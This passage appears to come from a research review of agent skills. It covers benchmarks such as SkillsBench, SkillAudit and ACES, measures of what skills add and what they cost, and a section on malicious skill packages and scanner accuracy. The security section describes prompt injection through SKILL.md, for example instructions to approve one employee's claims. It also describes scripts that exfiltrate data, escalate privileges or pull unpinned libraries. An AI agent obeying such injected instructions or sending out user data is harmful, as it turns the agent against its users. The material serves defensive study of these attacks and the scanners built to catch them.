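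The table gives the main scores out of 100. Scores for the generated skills are averages over the six models that wrote them. In the One-Shot method, the model writes the skill in a single pass. With Self Feedback, it revises the skill after trying it, and with Teacher Feedback, it can question a teacher that has the human-written version. Skill Creator is a structured procedure adapted from Anthropic's.

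| Source of the skill | Executability | Share of skills used | Match with expected steps | Tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | – | – | 70.2 | 10.2 |
| Human-written | 53.0 | 87.7 | 84.5 | 74.5 |
| One-Shot | 45.7 | 71.0 | 75.2 | 30.4 |
| Self Feedback | 43.7 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 31.1 |
| Teacher Feedback | 46.2 | 60.2 | 74.5 | 27.5 |
| Skill Creator | 47.6 | 84.5 | 75.3 | 27.3 |

Ranking the four methods by executability gives the exact reverse of ranking them by correct tasks. The differences are small, though, and across all 24 combinations of method and model, the rank correlation between executability and correct tasks is about 0.42. The score seems to contain some information about success, but it can be badly wrong. Sonnet 4.6's skills with Teacher Feedback scored 56.7 for executability, higher than the human-written ones, yet the agent completed only 34.8% of tasks with them.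 Part of the human-written skills' advantage comes from how the tasks were selected, since Zhong and colleagues kept only task variations that an agent had solved at least once with those skills.

Using a skill or following plausible steps didn't guarantee success either. The agent used Skill Creator's skills more often than the other generated skills but got the fewest tasks right with them. Without any skill, its steps matched the expected ones fairly well, scoring 70.2, but it completed only about a tenth of the tasks. A skill Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for calculating earthquake distances gave precise instructions with a fixed plate name, column names and map projection. It failed on variations that needed a different plate or projection.

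Executability also depends on which agent uses the skill. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. On 32 of the tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others, and the trajectories showed agents struggling to implement or adapt procedures the skills recommended.

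Cheng and colleagues also tried to choose better skills before running them, by breaking each task into basic operations and ranking relevant marketplace skills by how well they supported those operations. This raised the pass rate of the top-ranked skill by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points over ranking by relevance alone, in three combinations of model and harness. The test had only 23 tasks, so the improvement is roughly one more task completed.

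## What a skill adds to task success and what it costs

A high pass rate with a skill may mostly reflect what the agent can do without it. In the SkillAudit tests in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment*, agents running GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness passed 94.6% of checklist items with the relevant skill installed and 76.3% without it, a gain of about 18 points.

### How paired runs measure the gain

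In SkillAudit, an LLM judge marks both outputs of a paired run against the same checklist, and the gain is:

gain = (items passed with the skill - items passed without it) / total items

A checklist for the expense skill might have ten items, such as a correct total for each category and a flag on every claim over the limit. If an agent passes nine items with the skill and seven without it, the gain is (9 - 7) / 10 = 0.2. A stronger agent might pass nine items with or without the skill, so its gain from the same skill would be zero.

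Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, also report a normalized gain, which compares the improvement with the room available for it:

normalized gain = (score with - score without) / (1 - score without)

For the first agent this is 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67, so the skill closes two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score. The measure is useful for comparing agents with different starting points, but near the top of the scale it exaggerates small changes. An agent that drops from 0.95 to 0.90 has a normalized gain of -1, and the gain is undefined for an agent that starts at 1, because the formula divides by zero.

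A single pair of runs is also weak evidence. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task with or without the skill, it will succeed only with the skill in a quarter of all pairs and only without it in another quarter. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this noise from an overall result. It removes much less from SkillAudit's score for an individual skill, which comes from at most three tasks with one run per condition.

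### Expert-written skills on difficult tasks

SkillsBench measures how much carefully chosen skills add to agents' success on difficult tasks. It now has 87 tasks in eight domains, and Li and colleagues estimate that 81 of them would take a human specialist without AI more than an hour. Each task has human-written instructions, a container with the data, a reference solution and a verifier. Contributors supplied skills for a class of problems, and the maintainers rejected skills that gave away a task's file names, commands or expected outputs.

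Agents attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, in 18 combinations of model and harness. That makes 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points and a normalized gain of 25.5%. All 18 combinations improved, but by very different amounts, as these examples show:

| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills (%) | Pass rate with skills (%) | Gain (points) | Normalized gain (%) |
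|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Many articles still cite a rise from 24.3% to 40.6%, which comes from an earlier version of the benchmark. O'Reilly's *Agent skills work but the research shows most teams are building them wrong*, for example, describes that version's 84 tasks in 11 domains and its average gain of 16.2 points. The two versions have different task lists, so the higher pass rates in the current version don't measure how much agents have improved.

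The ten tasks that benefited most account for almost half of the average gain (7.7 of the 16.6 points). They improved by 67.0 points on average, and the other 77 tasks by about 10. On one of the ten, which involves replaying a language model's prefix cache, agents succeeded in 1 of 54 runs without the skills and 51 of 54 with them.

Gains also differ by domain, from 9.7 points in mathematics and operations research to 28.8 in natural science. Some of these averages come from very few tasks. The second-largest gain, 24.1 points for media and content production, comes from five. *SkillsBench Review*, by evaluatingevals, objected that the earlier version's most striking result, a gain of 51.9 points in healthcare, came from two tasks. The current version has no separate healthcare domain. The review also points out that the benchmark doesn't account for how often each kind of task comes up at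 work.

Li and colleagues probably also raised the average by rejecting candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions. This makes the benchmark better at detecting differences between agents, but it removes tasks on which a good skill adds nothing. They acknowledge that skills lengthen the agent's context and that they had no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

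#### Longer skills and larger sets

Li and colleagues compared the gain across tasks whose skills differed in length and number:

| Skills supplied with the task | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 |
| Standard length | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 |
| One skill | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 10.1 |

They conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive documentation. The table supports this only loosely because each task has one fixed set of skills, so the rows compare different tasks. Skill writers may write longer documents for work that is harder to explain. To find out whether shortening a long skill would raise its gain, someone would have to test both versions on the same task.

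In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. In three combinations of model and harness, the agent wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those, and its pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. In SkillLearnBench, however, generated skills roughly tripled the number of tasks completed. One likely reason for the difference is that writing skills took effort away from solving the task in SkillsBench. Li and colleagues also found that agents never opened some of the skills they wrote, and that some skills gave confident but incorrect advice.

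#### Tasks made worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, both on a task about scheduling exams and on one about detecting data theft on a network. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so 7.4 points is a difference of four runs. The next four tasks each lost 5.6 points, or three runs. Several of these losses could be due to chance.

The trajectories suggest how a skill could cause such a loss. Some skills prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed, some replaced an approach the agent would have carried out better, and some directed the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues propose that SKILL.md should state a procedure's expected cost and limits and include a simpler fallback.

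### Public skills in ordinary projects

Results are less favorable when researchers test public skills on existing software. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) pairs each of 98 public software-engineering skills with a real GitHub repository, fixed at a particular version. Only a few skills helped. The best added 17.7 points by supplying a procedure the agent would otherwise have skipped, while the worst subtracted 17.0 points. Agents using harmful skills followed the skill's template even where it contradicted the task. Cheng and colleagues describe the gains as limited, with some losses where a skill conflicted with the surrounding project.

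This is compatible with the average gain of 11.6 points for software engineering in SkillsBench, where contributors matched skills to tasks and tasks that showed no difference were excluded. A developer who installs a public skill doesn't get one matched to their tasks, and those tasks may include some where the skill makes no difference.

Agents also have to find a suitable skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports tests in which agents had to retrieve skills from a collection of about 34,000. The gains from skills shrank as conditions became more realistic, and in the hardest setting pass rates were close to those without skills. Revising the retrieved skills for each request recovered much of the loss if the skills were already reasonably relevant and well written. The 16.6-point gain in SkillsBench is therefore best read as an estimate of what a good skill adds on a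 task that suits it.

### Credit for reading the skill

The ACES study by Kevin and colleagues covers skills in production use. It has 947 paired cases from 58 skills and four harnesses. The average composite score was 0.746 with the skill and 0.533 without it, a gain of 0.213. The composite is the plain average of six metrics:

| Metric | Average gain | Contribution to the composite gain |
|---|---|---|
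| Skill execution | 0.326 | 0.054 |
| Behavior check | 0.298 | 0.050 |
| Skill efficiency | 0.276 | 0.046 |
| Goal accuracy | 0.217 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy | 0.143 | 0.024 |
| Security | 0.020 | 0.003 |

(The security gain here is what remains after subtracting the other five from the total.)

The largest gains are in metrics that partly measure whether the agent used the skill. An agent without the skill can't pass the skill-execution checks for activation and script execution. Behavior check can also give credit for using the skill, since an author may list "read SKILL.md before acting" among the expected behaviors.

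A version of the expense skill that had no effect on the report could still raise the composite score. An agent that read and followed the skill could pass all four skill-execution checks. Without it, the agent might pass only the check on recovering from errors. The skill would therefore raise the agent's skill-execution score from 0.25 to 1, which would add 0.75 / 6, or 0.125, to the composite.

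Kevin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without the skill may be unable to satisfy these two metrics. The two metrics together contribute 0.104 to the composite gain, or about half of it. Some of that contribution probably reflects a real improvement, because an expected behavior can also be useful, such as checking a result before reporting it. The average gain on the other four metrics is 0.164.

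Kevin and colleagues' corrected figure is an outcome-only gain of 0.180, the average of the gains in accuracy and goal accuracy. It still includes some credit for using the skill, because one of the five accuracy questions is whether the agent identified the correct skill. That question alone can change the accuracy score by 0.2, more than the whole accuracy gain of 0.143. Goal accuracy, which rose from 0.472 to 0.689, is the clearest evidence in the study that users got more of what they asked for.

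The composite gain was positive in 73% of cases, zero in 18% and negative in 9%. Some negative cases came from runs that broke down for reasons other than the skill. In others, the agent read the skill and then gave a truncated answer, skipped a check or made extra tool calls without improving the result.

Cases from the same skill are not independent, so Kevin and colleagues also calculated an interval by repeatedly resampling whole skills, which gave a range of 0.190 to 0.235. In another check, on the cases they could reconstruct, they counted every missing with-skill result as a failure, which lowered the composite gain from 0.215 to 0.184. These checks make it unlikely that the gain is a statistical accident. They don't address the fact that the skill's author usually chose the tasks, or the reliability of the LLM judges on live runs, which Kevin and colleagues did not measure.

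### Why stronger agents often gain less

SkillAudit tested 226 highly ranked public skills in six combinations of model and harness. The table gives the average score without a skill and the average gain. The last column divides the gain by the remaining gap to a perfect score.

| Model and harness | Score without the skill | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Codex | 0.630 | 0.248 | 67% |
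| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 0.647 | 0.207 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 0.718 | 0.185 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.763 | 0.183 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode | 0.794 | 0.130 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 0.799 | 0.164 | 82% |

The correlation between the score without a skill and the gain is -0.90. This is partly built in, because the gain is the with-skill score minus the no-skill score. If every agent scored 0.95 with a skill, whatever it scored without one, the correlation would be exactly -1. If the two scores were unrelated and equally spread out, it would still be about -0.71.

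The table does show that skills narrowed the differences between agents. Their scores ranged from 0.630 to 0.799 without skills and from about 0.85 to 0.96 with them. Some of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, because an agent that already passes every checklist item on a task cannot improve on it. Without skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed every item on 50.3% of tasks, compared with 23.9% for the older Sonnet 4 in the same harness. Sonnet 4.6 gained less from skills than Sonnet 4 did, but skills closed a larger share of its remaining gap to a perfect score.

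Yu and colleagues also grouped the 643 tasks for GPT-5.4 in Codex by the agent's score without the skill. The average gain from the skill was 0.648 for tasks with scores below 0.5, 0.269 for those between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.034 for those above 0.8. These differences are probably exaggerated because each condition was run only once. Some tasks are in the lowest group because the agent had a bad run, and a second attempt would tend to go better even without a skill. The highest group has the opposite bias.

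That highest group contains 60% of the tasks. SkillAudit is supposed to generate tasks that the agent can't already do well, but it did so only part of the time. The overall gain of 0.183 therefore combines many tasks that had little room for improvement with a smaller number on which the skill made a large difference.

In SkillsBench, baseline scores (those without skills) are further from the maximum, and the link between baseline and gain nearly disappears. The correlation across its 18 combinations is about -0.03. It would be about -0.33 without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had both the lowest baseline and the smallest gain. To benefit from a skill, an agent seems to need both room to improve and the ability to follow the skill's instructions.

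The gain from a skill can shrink when a company upgrades its model. When Kevin and colleagues switched to GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, the agent did much better without the skills than it had before, so the measured gain fell even though performance with the skills stayed high. They recommend retesting skills after each model update.

### Time and tokens

A skill can improve the result and still make each run more expensive. SkillAudit calculates the savings from the same paired runs:

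time gain = (time without - time with) / time without

token gain = (tokens without - tokens with) / tokens without

combined gain = 0.5 × time gain + 0.5 × token gain

SkillAudit limits the time and token gains to between -1 and 1, with positive values meaning savings. If the expense skill cuts a run from 150 to 120 seconds but raises token use from 20,000 to 26,000, the time gain is 0.20, the token gain is -0.30 and the combined gain is -0.05. SkillAudit leaves out pairs of runs in which either run failed every checklist item.

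With GPT-5.4 in Codex, the average gain was -0.133 for time and -0.238 for tokens, or -0.186 combined, so on average skills added more time and tokens than they saved. Of the 23 occupational categories, only office and administrative work had a clear combined saving, while farming, fishing and forestry had a combined gain near zero.

However, average time rose only from 157 to 165 seconds, and average tokens from about 40,000 to 43,000. The -0.186 doesn't mean that total time and token use rose by 18.6%, because the formula gives more weight to overruns than to savings. If one task drops from 200 seconds to 100 and another rises from 100 to 200, the total time is unchanged, but the time gains are 0.5 and -1, which average -0.25.

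The token figure also leaves out cached input tokens and the agent's output, so it doesn't capture the full cost. But the agent passes more checklist items with a skill. Dividing the average tokens by the average pass rate gives about 45,000 with a skill and 52,000 without. By that rough measure, agents with skills used fewer tokens for the amount of work that passed, though this matters only if the extra checklist items are worth having.

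### How skills cause failures and extra work

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for cases in which a skill caused a failure or a large increase in cost. They took tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, added up to five similar public skills for each original skill, and ran the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode. They changed only the skill within each comparison.

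The study counted a run with the skill as a functional failure if it failed when another run of the same task passed, either with no skill or with a similar one. In a cost regression, both runs passed, but the run with the skill used more tokens and more time, and more than twice as much of at least one. Removing duplicates and doubtful cases from 665 candidates left 125 functional failures and 182 cost regressions.

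Dong and colleagues deliberately searched for problems, so these numbers don't show how often problems occur. Only some of the cases show that using a skill was worse than using none. Of the functional failures, only 38 are compared with a run without a skill. In the other 87, a different skill succeeded, which shows that the choice of skill mattered. For the cost regressions, 128 of the 182 comparisons were with a run without a skill.

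| Cause | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional failures** | **125** | |
| Required element wrong | 46 | The agent used the wrong method, value or format |
| Required element missing | 36 | The agent left out something the task asked for |
| Output in the wrong place | 24 | The agent saved files somewhere other than the required location |
| Environment mismatch | 13 | The skill led to a broken dependency, or to tests under different conditions from the verifier's |
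| Obstructive procedure | 4 | The agent ran out of budget before finishing |
| Skill not applicable | 2 | The description gave a misleading idea of when to use the skill |
| **Cost regressions** | **182** | |
| Excessive checking | 67 | The agent repeated tests, rebuilds or checklists |
| Long skill text | 43 | The instructions made every model call more expensive |
| Heavy procedure | 30 | The agent built the result in a needlessly complicated way |
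| Dependency repair | 22 | The agent had to install or fix software first |
| Excessive exploration | 17 | The agent inspected too much before starting |
| Long supporting files | 3 | The agent loaded extra references or examples |

Irrelevant skills caused very few of the functional failures. More often, the skill was relevant but the agent followed it too literally. In one task, the agent had to make the settings of a document-search demo adjustable, including the choice of model. The skill's example covered only the search settings, and the agent left out the choice of model. In a spreadsheet task, the agent gave net exports as a fraction of GDP when the task asked for a percentage, so its values were about 100 times too small.

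The expense skill could fail in the same way. If its template has totals only by category, an agent may fill it in and stop, even when the user also asked for totals by employee. Dong and colleagues recommend separating a task's requirements from a skill's examples, defaults and optional steps, so that agents don't confuse them.

The cost regressions have a similar pattern, with extra steps accounting for 114 of the 182 cases and text that lengthened the context for 46. Skill authors can reduce context length by moving long material into files that the agent opens only when needed. To reduce extra steps, they need to say when less checking is enough. An instruction to "recheck every total", for instance, might be sensible for an annual audit but wasteful for three taxi receipts.

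Attributing an individual failure to a skill is difficult because an agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time by chance. Dong and colleagues inspected the trajectories by hand to see whether the agent's mistake followed from the skill, which reduces the risk of wrongly blaming the skill but relies on their interpretation. Their tool, SkillTriage, assigns a cause automatically and matched their label in 111 of the 125 functional failures and 132 of the 182 cost regressions. It starts from cases where people have already confirmed that the skill was responsible, so it doesn't test this itself.

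### Shorter skills and total cost

Cutting text from a skill may save money, but it can also remove details that the agent then has to work out for itself. To test this, Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Skill Remember?*, rewrote SkillsBench skills but left the tasks, environments and verifiers unchanged. Their results show what happens when the same task has a shorter skill, which the comparison by length in SkillsBench does not.

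One kind of rewrite preserved code and API details (the exact calls a program makes to other software), another preserved rules and formulas, and a third preserved the order of steps and checks. A simple linear model was trained to choose among the three, using features of the task and skills such as length, share of code and number of formulas. The table gives the results for 20 tasks held out from training, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Gemini CLI. Every value is a ratio to the original skill's value.

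| Rewrite | Quality | Skill tokens | Agent tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and API details | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rules and formulas | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Steps and checks | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Chosen for each task | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Total token use is the tokens in the skill plus those the agent uses while working. The rewrite that kept steps and checks produced the shortest skills, but agents used 14% more tokens and did worse work. Xing and colleagues suggest that a shortened skill may lack a command, threshold or file convention, so the agent uses tokens exploring and debugging.

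The ratios also imply that the skill text made up about 5% of the total cost, so cutting the text by 40% would save about 2% of the total if the agent worked as before. Most of the possible saving, and most of the risk, comes from changes in how the agent behaves after reading the skill.

Choosing a rewrite for each task cut the total cost by 7.0% and kept the quality of the original. The advantage over always preserving code and API details was small, one point of cost and four of quality, and could be due to chance because only 17 to 19 tasks produced valid results under each rewrite. When Xing and colleagues instead trained the model to consider only quality, quality was 1.02 but the total cost rose to 1.03.

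The same rewrites saved more with other agents, an average of 14.7% across Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered all 86 usable tasks, including the 66 that Xing and colleagues used to develop the method, so it may overstate the saving on new tasks. All these savings are relative to the original skill, and a rewritten skill can still cost more to run than no skill.

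## Vulnerabilities in the skill package

Installing a skill gives its author some influence over an agent that can read files, run commands and use the network. Reviewing the package can reveal some of the dangers before anyone runs the skill. Each finding may be a mistake, an attack or a capability the skill needs for its job.

The expense-report skill could contain any of these. If its script installs the newest version of its Python library on every run, anyone who took over that library could run code on the user's computer, so the skill is vulnerable even though its author meant no harm. If the script secretly sends employees' claims to the author's server, the skill is malicious. If it logs in to the company's accounting system to fetch the claims, it has a dangerous power, but the finance department may want it to have that power.

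These cases can look alike in the code. A line that sends data to an outside address may be looking up an exchange rate or stealing the data. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to ask whether the task needs the action and whether the description discloses it. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore doesn't count a skill as malicious if the only evidence is that a scanner flagged it or a source called it vulnerable, suspicious or dual-use.

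### Four classes of risk

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four classes based on established security lists. It divides these classes into 14 patterns, which the researchers drew up after reading 500 skills. The last column gives the share of 31,132 public skills in which their scanner found each class.

| Class | Meaning | How it might appear in the expense skill | Share of skills |
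|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions that turn the agent against the user's wishes or its own rules | SKILL.md tells the agent to approve every claim from one employee | 0.7% |
| Data exfiltration | Code that collects private data or sends it to an outsider | The script uploads the claims to the author's server | 13.3% |
| Privilege escalation | Access beyond what the task needs | The script asks for administrator rights to total a spreadsheet | 11.8% |
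| Supply chain | Outside code that can change after a review, or code that hides its purpose | The script uses whatever version of the library is newest | 7.4% |

The shares add up to more than the overall rate of 26.1% because 44.2% of the flagged skills have risks in at least two classes. The class names are also more definite than the evidence supports. "Data exfiltration", for example, includes sending data to a fixed outside address, which many ordinary programs do.

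### How common the risks are

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132.

Their scanner, SkillScan, first picks out candidates using text-matching rules and LLM Guard, an open-source set of classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads each candidate's instructions and scripts and judges whether the risk is real. The first stage picked out 12,847 skills, and 8,126 of them remained after the second.

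Two security researchers labeled 200 other skills by hand to test the scanner. The text-matching rules alone had 91.2% recall and 71.4% precision. Adding the second stage raised precision to 86.7% but lowered recall to 82.5%, because it removed many false alarms but also some real problems. Some verdicts changed when Liu and colleagues repeated the classification or reworded its prompt. They estimated the true rate at between 23% and 30%.

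About half of the flagged skills, or 12.8% of all skills, have only low-severity problems, such as a library with no fixed version. Another 8.1% have a medium-severity pattern at worst, and 5.2% have a high-severity one, which Liu and colleagues say strongly suggests malicious intent.

The researchers' manual review gives weaker support for that description. Of the 87 skills they considered riskiest, only 23 showed clear signs of malice. Severity depends on the pattern alone, so a script that downloads and runs outside code counts as high severity even if it is the normal installer for a well-known product. The 5.2% is therefore better read as the share of skills that need closer inspection than as the share that are malicious. There could also have been more malicious skills shortly before the study, because 17.3% of the skills in the original crawl had already disappeared, and marketplaces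 may have removed some of them for being malicious.

Skills with scripts had a higher vulnerability rate (40.6%) than those with only instructions (24.2%), partly because several of the 14 vulnerability patterns can occur only in code.

#### Security skills and the 67.4% rate

Liu and colleagues also sorted 1,218 skills by purpose. SkillScan flagged 60 of the 89 security skills (67.4%), the highest rate of any category. Many of these skills help a tester break into a system with its owner's permission, so they have to search for passwords and sensitive files. A scanner that looks for those actions will flag these skills even when they behave exactly as described.

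Liu and colleagues read the 60 flagged skills and judged that 68.3% behaved like legitimate security tools. The other 31.7% had signs of a real problem, such as a deceptive description. Multiplying 67.4% by 31.7% gives an adjusted rate of 21.4%.

They describe this as above the average for all skills, but it is below the overall rate of 26.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only the rate for security skills includes this correction. A similar review would probably also lower the 54.5% rate for system administration skills, because many of them need broad access to work.

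### Disagreement among scanners

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own reports classify 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory as malicious or suspicious.

Much of this variation comes from the choice of scanner. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills it checked on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh, while an analysis based on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. Both flagged a higher share on ClawHub, where skills contain scripts far more often, but both gaps were smaller than the one between the marketplaces' own figures.

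Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh marketplace. They were Cisco's scanner, the GPT-5.3 analysis and the marketplace's three outside services (Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket). Of the 27,111 skills, 8,402 (31%) were flagged by at least one scanner.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
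| Five | 33 |

Only one scanner raised an alarm in 72% of the cases, and all five flagged just 0.12% of the 27,111 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues also report a lower share of skills with at least one alarm, 19.29%, but for a different set of 62,219 skills from Skills.sh. That figure probably covers only the marketplace's three services, because the GPT-5.3 analysis alone flagged more skills than that.

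A service that checks libraries for known malware and a language model that looks for suspicious instructions may each find real problems that the other misses, so low agreement between scanners doesn't show which one is wrong. But when agreement is low, a claim such as "31% of skills are malicious" depends on counting every alarm from every tool as correct.

Counting by repository inflates the figures further. If a single flagged skill makes a whole repository count as malicious, 45.9% of the repositories on Skills.sh do. Repositories with many skills are more likely to be counted this way because each skill is another chance for a flag.

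### What the surrounding repository adds

A scanner usually checks only the skill folder, although many skills are part of a larger software project. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks suspicious on its own, but much less so inside a project that manages cloud servers.

To test how much this context matters, Holzbauer and colleagues started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged as serious. They sampled 3,000 skill-repository pairs and were able to copy the repository in 2,887 cases. A language model then read parts of the skill, the project's README and up to three other files, and judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. The skill's subject matched the project's at least moderately in about 72% of cases.

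Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check is also cheap, at about one cent per pair.

The 0.52% figure probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that are malicious. A pair counted as suspicious only if its repository looked malicious, so a harmful skill inside a harmless project would not count. An attacker who controls a repository can also write a reassuring README. Two researchers checked a sample of 18 repositories and judged them all benign, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true malicious rate as high as about 15%. The study gives good reason to think that many alarms have an innocent explanation, but it does not show that nearly all of them do.

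Examining a skill's context can reveal new risks as well as rule out suspected ones. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory send users to GitHub for a skill instead of keeping their own copy. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned repositories. A stranger could have taken over those addresses and replaced the contents. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. A scan of the original files can't detect this risk because it comes from how the marketplace delivers them. Marketplaces can prevent it by storing a fixed copy of each skill, as ClawHub does.

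### Testing detectors on known malicious skills

Measuring how many malicious skills a scanner misses requires a collection of skills with known labels, so prevalence studies can't do it. The results depend heavily on which skills are in the collection.

#### Generated and wild samples

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 are "wild", meaning that attackers had published them. A language model generated another 3,214 to cover 108 combinations of delivery method, harmful behavior and position in the package. The remaining 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners.

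Each generated skill had to show its intended behavior in a sandbox before it entered the benchmark. For attacks through instructions, a skill also counted as verified if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so "verified" doesn't always mean that the attack worked.

The table shows five of the twelve detector configurations in the test.

| Detector | Recall on all malicious skills | Recall on wild skills only | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
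|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

(The 92% comes from adding up Sentry's results for the four most common behaviors in the wild set.)

VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines, improves by 66 points when the test includes only wild skills, because the wild set is narrow. In that set, 86.6% of the skills deliver malware, and two accounts published 81% of all the skills. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials.

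The Sentry and Cisco configurations with a language model do well on both the full and wild tests, so Guo and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the two tests rank detectors "almost oppositely". The large changes in rank are mostly among the other detectors. Neither test set has the mix of attacks that a marketplace would face. The generated skills spread attacks across many types by design, while the wild ones mostly reflect a few large campaigns.

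The harmless set also favors VirusTotal. It contains popular ClawHub skills that had passed the marketplace's security screening, which uses VirusTotal, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. In their data, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it checked. VirusTotal probably raised only four false alarms in MalSkillBench largely because of how Guo and colleagues chose the harmless skills.

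Guo and colleagues also tried tools made for other purposes, such as scanners for software packages and filters for prompt injection. One of these, Attention Tracker, had a recall of 100% because it flagged every skill, including all 4,000 harmless ones.

#### Skills from unfamiliar sources

Wang and colleagues combined 13 public sources into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They removed duplicates and left out 34 skills that were labeled malicious in one place and harmless in another. They then trained simple text classifiers, which learn the words or character sequences typical of malicious skills, and compared them with three existing scanners.

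With a random split, where training and test skills come from the same sources, the best classifier caught about 96% of malicious skills and flagged 9.4% of harmless ones. The picture changed when Wang and colleagues kept three whole sources out of training and tested on those:

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
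| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without a language model | 0% | 0.6% |

No detector combined high recall with few false alarms. The classifier still caught nearly all the malicious skills, but it also flagged most unfamiliar harmless ones. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so on this test its warnings were evidence that a skill was harmless.

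Most of the test skills came from two collections. One supplied 728 of the 839 malicious skills and no harmless ones, and the other supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills. The exact rates could therefore change a lot with different sources. But the same problem appeared in a smaller test that held out one source at a time, where the classifier flagged between 50% and 93% of harmless skills.

#### Combining the package with a test run

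Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner, without its optional language model, flagged 73 of the malicious skills (a recall of 0.91) and 33 of the harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 0.55). With the language model Qwen3 8B, recall fell to 0.85 and the false-positive rate rose to 0.67.

Truong-Le and colleagues also built their own detector, which gives a language model the skill's text, the results of static rules and a record of a restricted sandbox run. Its recall of 0.85 matched that of Cisco's scanner with Qwen3 8B, but it flagged only five harmless skills, a false-positive rate of 0.08. The sandbox record helped most. The detector found 68 of the 80 malicious skills with all the evidence, and 28 without that record.

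The new detector also used a much larger language model than Cisco's, so this doesn't show that its design alone is better. Two-thirds of the skills labeled harmless in the full collection came from a public list that Truong-Le and colleagues did not check for security problems, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct.

### Why one scanner gets such different results

Cisco's scanner appears in all three tests with known labels, and its recall ranges from 2.5% to 92.7%.

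| Test | Set-up | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model; one alert of any kind is enough | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B; the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | Static rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
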